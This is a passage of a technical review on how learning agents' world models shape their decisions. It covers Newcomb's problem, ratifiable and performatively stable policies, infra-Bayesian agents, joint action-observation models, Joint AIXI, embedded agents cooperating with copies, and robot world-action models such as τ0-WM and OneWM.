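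*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) connects each theory's advice to the data needed to estimate it. Evidential decision theory judges an action by P(outcome | a), which researchers can estimate by watching similar agents choose. Causal decision theory judges it by P(outcome | do(a)), which they can estimate by assigning actions to agents at random, provided the predictor cannot foresee the assignments. If half the opaque boxes in such a trial were full, a model trained on the results would predict $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both.

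Either set of numbers fits the form p(o′ | h, a). Everitt and colleagues make the same point about classical expected utility theory, which requires a distribution over outcomes for each action but doesn't specify whether that distribution should be evidential or causal. The agent's decision theory therefore depends on the training data and how engineers fit the model to them, as well as on the world model's interface.

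Philosophers disagree about which advice is right. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4 per cent of 931 respondents favoured two-boxing and 21.3 per cent one-boxing. The case for two-boxing is that the opaque box is already full or empty, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way.

Evidential reasoning also has problem cases. Everitt and colleagues imagine a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Petting a kitten is then evidence of infection, so evidential decision theory advises against it, although petting doesn't cause the infection. How well such reasoning serves a learning agent depends largely on whether the pattern in its log still holds once the agent acts on it. An agent that stops petting kittens is no less likely to have the parasite, just as an agent that decides in advance to hug every bear in FuzzyBear doesn't meet more teddies. But an agent that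 switches to one-boxing does find the box full 99 per cent of the time, because the predictor foresees the new choices too.

This is why simple trial and error can favour one-boxing. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent follows evidential decision theory if it repeats whatever preceded high rewards in similar problems. In an online comment, Vanessa Kosoy criticises decision theorists for assuming that learning a model and deciding with it are separate problems. She argues that a type of world model is meaningful only together with an algorithm for learning it.

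The way the reward is calculated can also determine what the agent chooses. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an overseer who scores the agent's choice. If the overseer sees how much money the agent won, the agent's own decision theory determines the choice, but if the overseer sees only the choice and has to estimate the winnings, the method of estimation determines it. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, an overseer who conditions on the choice would score taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. An overseer who treats the choice as an intervention would always score taking both boxes $1,000 higher than taking one.

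### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend directly on the policy as well as on the state and the action. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it sometimes takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. When the predictor knows only the policy, two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the value of q.

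Their main theorem covers agents that learn a value for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest value. If such an agent's policy settles and its values for that policy become accurate, the policy is ratifiable. Otherwise the agent would learn that another action was better and switch to it. Agents that never stop exploring therefore can't settle on one-boxing, even though it earns the most. An agent that stops exploring early can settle on it, because it may never learn what taking both boxes pays.

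A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but the agent may not reach it. In Death in Damascus, Death knows the agent's policy and goes to Damascus or Aleppo with the same probabilities as the agent. The agent gets 10 for avoiding him and 0 for meeting him. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to choose each city half the time. An agent that takes its highest-valued action except on rare exploratory steps never gives the two cities equal probability, so its policy never settles.

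Softmax agents do better here. They give every action some probability, with more for higher-valued actions, and concentrate on the highest-valued one as a temperature parameter falls. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version where meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy, again the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. In at least 20,000 simulations per cooling schedule, the agents reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

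Slow cooling doesn't always work. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions where the only ratifiable policy chooses each with equal probability, but an agent close to that policy learns to move away from it. They prove that a softmax agent almost surely never converges to it.

Bell and colleagues also tried rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses moves with the same probabilities as the agent. The agent scored 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. An agent that always played rock would draw every round, which is the best possible average. But against an opponent who always plays rock, paper looks better, so a learner switches. In five runs each, softmax agents and agents that explored occasionally kept changing their favourite move. The researchers conjecture that neither kind converges, but haven't proved it.

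### What repeated retraining can reach

The agents in those experiments had no world model, and Bell and colleagues leave agents with one to later work. But similar reasoning applies to a system that repeatedly fits a world model to its current policy's data and then plans with it. Researchers study this cycle as performative reinforcement learning. Let M(π) be the environment that results from deploying policy π, and let V(π′, M) be the value of a policy π′ in environment M. A policy π is performatively stable if

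V(π, M(π)) ≥ V(π′, M(π)) for every policy π′,

which means that it is the best policy in the environment it creates. A performatively optimal policy has the highest V(π, M(π)), taking each policy's own effect on the environment into account. In the repeated Newcomb game, two-boxing is stable and earns $1,000, while one-boxing is optimal and earns $1,000,000.

In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) point out that methods based on repeated retraining aim only at stable policies. Their algorithm makes small changes to the policy and estimates how they affect the total reward, including the effect of the environment's response. They prove that it finds an optimal policy efficiently if the environment responds smoothly and a bonus for varied actions is large enough to outweigh that response.

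A small change in the agent's policy can lead opponents to switch strategy altogether. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) therefore studies agents that draw a policy from a mixture at the start of each episode. For any environment, a learning rule can find a mixture that is stable in a limited, local sense. But in one of the paper's examples, whatever mixture the agent uses, it could gain by switching to another policy in the environments that the mixture creates.

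### Infra-Bayesian agents

An agent can avoid the trap in Newcomb's problem by comparing policies instead of actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to be exactly right. The agent can hold several hypotheses without assigning them probabilities. It scores each policy by its expected reward under the least favourable hypothesis and chooses the policy with the highest score. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent records the value they would have had, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan.

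In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The agent takes one box with probability p. A predictor with accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The average reward is therefore

10 [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p).

The expected payoff rises with p, the probability of taking one box, when the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55, and falls with p when α is below 0.55. At α = 0.9, for example, always taking one box earns $9 on average and always taking both earns $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy for the predictor's accuracy.

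Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Worst-case reasoning makes no difference when the problem is fully known, and an ordinary planner that compared policies using the same formula would make the same choices. The result supports evaluating whole policies, but it doesn't show that an agent can learn how a predictor responds.

A second experiment involved learning, but the environment did not respond to the policy. One of two arms pays $1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better arm occasionally costs $1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that they were in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent did not use one. The table shows results for Bayesian agents that always chose the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is the expected shortfall compared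 with the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution protected the agent against a badly wrong prior but hurt its performance when the world was probably safe. Aryal and colleagues have so far tested only problems in which the state doesn't change and there are only a few possible outcomes.

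### Is a longer history enough?

An engineer could reply that the forklift drivers respond to what they have seen the robot do, not to its policy as such. If the model's history included those encounters, p(o′ | h, a) would be correct again.

This works when people respond only to recorded behaviour. Suppose the probability that Newcomb's predictor fills the box equals the share of one-boxing in the last 100 rounds. Taking one box now costs $1,000 but raises the chance of a full box by one percentage point in each of the next 100 rounds. That is worth $10,000 a round, or $1,000,000 in total. A model that receives the last 100 actions can represent this effect, and even a planner that looks only one round ahead will choose one box. But the model can learn the effect only if the share of one-boxing varied in its training data.

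In the warehouse, the history would have to cover months and include other robots of the same type, because drivers learn from them too. The engineer could add a summary to the observations, such as how often the robots gave way last month.

A model can also infer the policy from recent behaviour. *Policy-conditioned Environment Models are More Generalizable* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses one network to compress the actions and states so far into a code for the policy. A second network receives this code along with the current state and action. The code improved predictions in simulated control tasks, even though the dynamics of those tasks don't depend on the policy, because it let a model with limited capacity concentrate on the situations each policy visits. The same design could learn how drivers respond to a policy, but only after that policy has acted for long enough to be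 inferred from its behaviour.

History isn't enough to predict the environment's response when someone can inspect the policy directly. If engineers install new weights overnight and the predictor reads them, yesterday's actions are a poor guide to what the predictor will do. The supervisor in Langlois and Everitt's experiment tested the agent's policy in simulation before letting it act, and so responded to behaviour that didn't appear in any history. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, studies environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations.

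An agent can choose poorly even when its history includes the prediction's result. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second if he expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. Once the agent sees the million, a world model correctly predicts $1,000,000 for taking only the second box and $1,001,000 for taking both. But an agent that would take both rarely sees the million, and it averages $11,000 if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. With the same predictor, an agent that takes only the second box when it is full, and both when it is empty, averages $990,010.

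Adding an opponent model raises the same issue. A model that predicts the opponent's next move from past play is another way of using the history. If the opponent responds to the policy itself, the opponent model needs the policy as an input. Game theory often assumes that opponents respond in the best possible way, but Bell and colleagues doubt that this is true of people on the road, who rarely reason well about unlikely disasters such as crashes.

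The more general remedy is to learn p(o′ | h, a, π), with the policy as a further input. MacDermott and colleagues describe the experiment that would provide the data, in which researchers randomly assign agents whole decision rules instead of single actions. In the repeated Newcomb game, they would vary q and record how often the box was full. Bell and colleagues mention networks that predict the expected reward of a whole policy as a possible solution, but say it is not yet clear how practical they are. A policy network can have millions of parameters, and an engineer who asks what would happen if the robot turned right would also have to specify the policy that chose the turn.

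## What changes when the model predicts the agent's own actions too?

A joint model predicts the agent's actions and observations together, so it has no free action input. For the warehouse robot, which turns left three times out of four, the model assigns a probability to each combination of turn and aisle.

| | Clear aisle | Blocked aisle |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| Right | 15% | 10% |

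The four entries add up to 100 per cent. They also show that the robot turns left 75 per cent of the time, which the free-action model leaves out. An engineer can still calculate the chance of a clear aisle when the robot turns right: 15 / (15 + 10) gives the same 60 per cent as before. But if the robot never turned right, both entries in the second row would be zero, and the result of the division would be undefined.

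### Three models of one machine

Baltieri and colleagues compare models by counting the states each one needs. Two histories share a state if they lead to the same predictions, so the count depends on what the model has to predict. An environment model has to predict the observations that would follow any sequence of actions, and an agent model the actions that would follow any sequence of observations. A joint model has to predict only what the agent and its environment actually do together.

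Their example is a small machine with a hidden bit, 0 or 1. The agent can reset the bit, which sets it by a fair coin toss, or hold it, which leaves it alone. After each action, a sensor reports the bit with some chance of error, say 10 per cent.

An environment model of this machine needs infinitely many states. If the sensor reads 1 after a reset, there is a 90 per cent chance that the bit is 1. If the agent then holds and the sensor reads 1 again, the probability rises to 98.8 per cent, and a third 1 raises it to 99.9 per cent. Each further 1 raises the probability slightly and so changes the prediction for the next reading, which means that no two of these histories can share a state.

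The agent in the example is a controller with three internal modes. It resets the bit, holds it, holds it once more if the reading after the first hold is 1, and then starts again with a reset. Three states are enough to predict its actions from the readings, but modeling the machine and the controller together takes five.

| Readings since the last reset | Next action | Chance that the bit is 1 now | Chance that the next reading is 1 |
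|---|---|---|---|
| The controller has finished holding | Reset | Makes no difference | 50% |
| 1 | Hold | 90% | 82% |
| 0 | Hold | 10% | 18% |
| 1, 1 | Hold | 98.8% | 89% |
| 0, 1 | Hold | 50% | 50% |

The controller never holds more than twice in a row, so the joint model doesn't have to keep track of longer runs of readings.

### Answers that the joint model can't supply

Baltieri and colleagues also define a limited environment model, which covers only actions within the agent's support. For those actions, it uses the same division as in the warehouse table:

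p(o | h, a) = P(a, o | h) / Σ_o′ P(a, o′ | h).

For any other action, the limited model outputs a failure symbol and enters a failure state that it never leaves. In the example, the limited model has six states, the five from the table plus the failure state.

They prove that the joint model always determines the limited model, including its states and transitions. The limited model therefore needs at most one more state than the joint model. But the division produces an ordinary conditional probability, so a confounder can distort it just as it can distort a standard world model.

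The theorem doesn't extend to the full environment model, because the joint process contains no evidence about actions that the agent never takes. Suppose that holding the bit three times in a row would break the machine. This controller never does that, so a machine that would break and one that wouldn't produce the same actions and readings with the same probabilities. Both have the same joint model, so an engineer couldn't use that model to determine which machine it was.

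The joint model also discards information that the engineer would need. If the readings since the last reset were 1 and then 0, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If they were 0 and 0, the chance that the bit is 1 is 1.2 per cent. In both cases the controller is about to reset, which erases the difference, so the joint model puts the two histories in the same state. But if someone forced the controller to hold instead, the next reading would be 1 half the time after the first history and 11 per cent of the time after the second.

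If the controller explored by taking a random action on one step in a hundred, every sequence of actions would have some chance of occurring, and the joint model would need infinitely many states too. The joint model is compact in the original example only because it leaves out what would happen after actions the controller would not take.

Baltieri and colleagues point out that a compact representation learned from an agent's own behaviour may describe the policy and environment together. Researchers who find such a representation inside a trained network can't assume it describes how the environment would respond to other actions.

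### Joint AIXI

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, treats its actions as coming from outside every environment it considers. Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct way to change this. Their Joint AIXI considers programs that generate the whole history, including the agent's actions. Let wᵢ be the prior weight of program i and νᵢ(h, a) the probability it gives to history h followed by action a. When Joint AIXI considers a, the program's weight becomes

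wᵢ(h, a) = wᵢ νᵢ(h, a) / Σⱼ wⱼ νⱼ(h, a).

A program therefore gains weight if it gave that action a high probability.

For example, suppose the robot considers two programs equally likely. In one, the warehouse is quiet, the robot turns left 90 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of deliveries arrive on time whichever way it turns. In the other, the warehouse is busy, the robot turns left 10 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent of deliveries arrive on time. With the turn as a free input, the chance of an on-time delivery is 60 per cent for either direction. Joint AIXI's rule gives

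0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76 per cent for left, and

0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 40 = 44 per cent for right,

although the turn makes no difference in either program. Ortega and colleagues' puzzle about the prize and the frog shows how the same step can lead to self-delusion.

A model that must predict the actions can also fail to learn how the environment responds to them. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment where the reward is 1 if the action is 1, and 0 if the action is 0. AIXI's mixture of environments can learn this rule whatever the actions are. But for some sequences of actions, the probability that Joint AIXI's mixture gives to the complete series of correct rewards tends to zero. No computer program could generate such a sequence, so they imagine that an adversary chooses it. They consider this worst case because Joint AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than anything its programs can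 do, so little guarantees that the programs predict those choices well.

The failure comes from programs that stop producing output, which can make the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than one. Normalisation divides each probability by their sum. The normalised mixture learns to predict any deterministic environment that never ends, even if an adversary picks the actions. It follows that the original mixture fails in the copying environment because it keeps giving some probability to the history ending, not because it comes to expect the wrong reward. Martin and colleagues interpret the end of the history as the agent's death.

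Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether normalisation also works in environments that involve chance, though they think it unlikely. They also don't know how Joint AIXI would behave in practice. Its own policy might never produce the sequences that cause the failure.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, also predicts its own actions, but it keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about its environment. An action therefore gives it evidence about its policy but none about the environment. It picks the action with the highest expected reward, given how it predicts it will act afterwards. Catt and colleagues showed that it comes to behave like AIXI under certain assumptions, including that its own policy is among those it considers.

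Reflective oracles make it possible to satisfy that assumption. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. It avoids paradoxes by sometimes answering at random. For example, a program might query the oracle about its own output and then output the opposite. No fixed answer would be right, but the oracle can answer at random so that each output has a probability of one half.

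### Beliefs about whole universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* presents embedded Bayesian agents, which have beliefs about universes. A universe here is a policy together with an environment, which may contain other agents. Like Joint AIXI, an embedded Bayesian agent updates its beliefs on both its own actions and its observations.

Predicting its own actions is not enough to make such an agent choose differently. Let w(π, ν) be the prior probability of policy π together with environment ν. If the prior treats the two as independent, so that w(π, ν) = w(π) w(ν), an agent that plans all the way ahead makes exactly the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent with a free action input. Its choices can differ only if its beliefs link the policy to the environment. The paper measures the link by

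S = log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) w(ν))].

Suppose the robot is equally likely to run program A or program B, and it knows that the robot in the next aisle runs the same program. The probability that both run A is 1/2. The product of the separate probabilities is 1/4, so S is log 2, or one bit. The robot's own actions are then evidence about the other robot.

According to the paper, such links are common because several AI systems may come from the same base model, and different designers may find similar solutions to a problem. They also follow from a preference for simple hypotheses, since a universe with two copies of a program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs. But a prior that favours linked universes may slow the agent's learning when no link exists.

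### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

Suppose two copies of a program play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. The table shows what one of them earns.

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 3 | 1 |

With a free action input that doesn't affect the copy, the copy cooperates with some probability q whatever the agent does. Cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth

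3q + 1(1 − q) = 2q + 1.

Defecting is better by 1 for every q, so both copies defect and earn 1 each.

Now suppose that the agent treats its action as evidence and knows that the other player is an exact copy. The copy does whatever the agent does, so the agent earns 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Both therefore cooperate.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also works out a repeated version in which the players don't know that they are copies. Each gives a prior probability α to facing a copy, and the remaining probability to facing an opponent whose policy is drawn independently from the same collection as its own. Both players care only about the reward in the current round, so they have no reason to fear retaliation. Cooperating is then worth more to a player than defecting exactly when the probability it gives to facing a copy is above one half.

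If α is small, both players start by defecting. But because they run the same program, their choices always match, and each match is evidence that they are copies. Let m be the prior probability that a policy from the collection would have defected in every round so far. The probability of a copy is then

α / (α + (1 − α)m).

Suppose that α is 10 per cent, that half of all policies defect in the first round, that a quarter defect in both of the first two, and that the share keeps halving for a few more rounds. The probability that the other player is a copy rises to 18, 31, 47 and then 64 per cent, so the players defect four times and then cooperate. The paper proves that they keep cooperating forever.

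This outcome depends on the prior. If 20 per cent of the collection consisted of policies that always defect, matching defections would be weaker evidence of a copy. The probability of a copy would never exceed 36 per cent, and the players would never cooperate.

### Why the true universe must be among the hypotheses

The paper's more general results rely on the grain-of-truth condition, which holds if the agent gives a nonzero prior probability to the universe it is actually in. Its predictions then converge to the true probabilities, even if other agents are learning and changing at the same time.

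The condition is hard to satisfy because the true universe includes the agent. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies that the other might follow, and each uses its list to work out its own best policy. If the first agent's policy is missing from the second agent's list, the second can add it. But this changes the second agent's beliefs and therefore its best policy, which may now be missing from the first agent's list. The paper constructs sets of universes that avoid this problem, using reflective oracles or a new device called a reflective universal inductor. No computer could run the resulting agents, and they all have to share the same oracle.

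The main result is that, in repeated games, agents that satisfy the condition and give every action some probability end up arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. Depending on the beliefs, the copies may all cooperate or all defect.

Correct predictions of what happens don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose two copies of an agent always cooperate. If each believes that the other would defect whenever it did, each expects a payoff of 1 from defecting, so they continue to cooperate. If each instead believes that the other would cooperate regardless, the expected payoff from defecting is 3, and cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. A record in which neither player ever defects is consistent with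 both beliefs. The joint process again doesn't determine what would follow an untried action, and here the agent's predictions about it come from its prior.

The paper proves that, because of the gap, any set of deterministic policies in general environments can form a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. For instance, an agent that believes any departure from its routine will lead to disaster would never depart from it, and so would never discover the mistake. Ordinary agents have this problem too, but the paper suggests that it could be worse for embedded agents, because they can take an unusual action as a sign that they live in a bad universe.

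### The causal theorist's objection

Causal decision theory recommends defecting against a copy, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's and defecting earns 1 more whatever the copy does. On this view, the relevant probability is P(copy cooperates | do(cooperate)), which equals q because intervening on one player's choice doesn't change the other's. The same argument supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist can agree that the agent and its copy will make the same choice and still deny that this is a reason to cooperate.

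*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replies that do(a), which treats the action as an intervention from outside, suits an agent that really is separate from the system it models. An embedded agent's choice comes from a computation inside the universe. If a copy of the agent runs the same computation, treating the choice as an intervention throws away information about the copy.

The reply is most convincing for exact, deterministic copies with identical inputs. They can't choose differently, so one can't defect while the other cooperates. For players that are only similar, the evidence comes from how often their choices matched in the past, when they may have been choosing for other reasons. Their choices could stop matching once one player starts to use the match as a reason for its choice.

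An ordinary agent with a free action input can also learn to cooperate. The paper gives an example in which the agent considers two kinds of environment, one where the opponent follows its own policy and one where the opponent copies the agent's action. After enough rounds in which the two players' actions match, the agent favors the second hypothesis and cooperates. It wrongly believes that its cooperation causes the opponent's, but its predictions are accurate as long as the two players are copies. The agent cooperates because the response it predicts depends on its action, and a model with a free action input can represent that dependence too.

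The paper also presents its approach as a way around Demski and Garrabrant's problem of logical counterfactuals. An embedded agent is unsure which program it is running, so it can consider the universes in which it takes a given action without supposing that its own program outputs something it doesn't. This works only while the agent remains unsure, so the paper requires every action to keep a nonzero probability.

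### Language models as joint models

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, whoever wrote it. A transcript of a software agent at work contains the agent's commands and the computer's replies in one sequence, so a model that predicts the whole transcript predicts both actions and observations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes embedded Bayesian agents as an idealised version of such models. It treats actions as evidence partly because these models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions.

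A model that treats actions as evidence can make misleading predictions. Suppose programmers in the training transcripts ran a certain repair command mostly when a database was damaged. If an agent runs the command on a healthy database, the model will treat it as evidence of damage and predict error messages, although the command damages nothing. An engineer who types the command into the transcript to find out what it would do will get the same misleading prediction. The computer's real reply soon corrects the agent, but nothing corrects a plan made entirely of predicted replies.

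Developers usually don't plan with the joint model. According to the paper, they use the pretrained predictor only as a starting point for the policy, which they then improve by reinforcement learning. WebDreamer, which uses a language model as a world model of websites, is an exception.

### Robot models that predict video and actions

Robotics researchers use the term "world-action model" for a network that generates future video and the robot's own actions together. *τ0-WM*, by Zhou, Chen and colleagues, describes a system with both a joint mode of this kind and a simulator that takes actions as a free input. The joint mode receives camera images, a written instruction and the robot's state, and predicts future video and a series of 30 actions. The simulator receives a proposed series of actions and predicts the resulting video and how far the task will progress.

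The training data include 17,800 hours of people controlling robots remotely, 6,500 hours of people using handheld grippers and 3,000 hours of first-person video. The joint mode can use all of this, because a recording without robot actions can still train the video predictions. On one task that the model hadn't been trained on, adding the gripper and first-person data to the robot recordings raised the success rate from 14 to 55 per cent. Zhou and colleagues also trained the simulator on many failures and recoveries, which are rare in successful demonstrations, because it has to predict the results of bad proposals as well as good ones.

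When the robot acts, the two modes work together:

1. The joint mode proposes four series of actions.
2. The system adds noise to each series and measures how well the joint mode removes it. A good score means that the series is typical of what the model has learned to do.
3. If even the best score is too low, the simulator predicts the outcome of all four series, and the system picks the outcome with the most progress.
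4. The joint mode then generates a new series of actions aimed at that outcome.

The table gives success rates in per cent from 20 attempts per task, without retries.

| Method | Tissue into box | Pen into box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint mode alone | 55 | 30 | 43 |
| With the check in step 2 | 65 | 35 | 50 |
| With the check and the simulator | 70 | 50 | 60 |

The check resembles MuZero's policy prior, which also favours actions that the agent is likely to take. Adding the simulator gave four more successes in 40 attempts, which is encouraging but could be partly luck. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of the simulator's predictions from that of letting the joint mode try again in step 4.

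*Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one network learns better when it predicts both video and actions. The model, OneWM, trains on a mixture of three kinds of example. In some, it receives all the actions and predicts only the video, as a standard world model does. In others, it predicts the actions too. In the rest, it receives the first few actions and predicts the remaining ones along with the video. Each predicted frame can depend on the actions up to that moment, but no predicted action can depend on future video.

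Su and colleagues compared OneWM with two versions that must always generate the actions. In one, the video part of the network never receives the actions. In the other, it receives only the noisy, half-generated actions. The table shows the resulting policies' success rates, in per cent, on three sets of simulated robot tasks.

| Tasks | Video part receives no actions | Video part receives noisy actions | OneWM |
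|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 92.45 | 92.60 | 94.95 |
| LIBERO-Plus, with changed scenes | 53.37 | 52.50 | 59.27 |
| RoboCasa365, with mobile robots | 28.32 | – | 36.68 |

Learning the effects of given actions therefore improved the policy, especially on the harder tasks. But when the lighting changed, OneWM succeeded 79.86 per cent of the time, compared with 84.24 per cent for the version whose video part receives no actions. An earlier model, Fast-WAM, also did better than OneWM on LIBERO, with 97.60 per cent.

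Su and colleagues also found that learning to generate actions made the predicted video more accurate. In earlier work, joint training improved both tasks in a model called WorldVLA, but in Cosmos 3 it improved action prediction and slightly reduced video quality.

A joint model, which predicts the agent's actions too, can also take actions as a free input and benefit from doing both. But combining the two kinds of training doesn't remove confounding, because the actions still come from demonstrations.

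### Predicting an action is not modelling the computer that chose it

A model that predicts the agent's actions doesn't necessarily represent the agent's hardware or reasoning. The controller in Baltieri and colleagues' example has three states because three are enough to predict what it does. A chip, a person following a list of rules or a much larger program could produce the same behaviour, and each would have the same agent model. A joint model of the warehouse robot might learn that turns become erratic when the battery gauge is low, without representing the processor that causes the errors. The model would then have little basis for predicting the effects of a fault that had never occurred.

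Even a correct prediction of the agent's future actions helps only if the planner uses it. In the earlier example, a ramp drains the robot's battery and makes it turn at random at the next junction. If a joint model has learned about the random turns, Joint AIXI and the embedded agent that plans all the way ahead still ignore this prediction, because they replace every predicted later action with the best one. They therefore overrate the ramp just as AIXI does.

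*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also describes an agent that plans one step ahead and relies on predictions of its own behaviour for the steps after that. This agent would expect the random turns and take the level aisle. It wouldn't need a model of batteries or processors if its history contained enough trips up the ramp.

The same limit applies to computing time in τ0-WM, a working system. It takes about 220 milliseconds to generate a series of actions on a single graphics processor, and longer when it also runs the simulator. It outputs video, actions and task progress, so it can predict what the robot will do next but not how long the computer will take to generate those actions.
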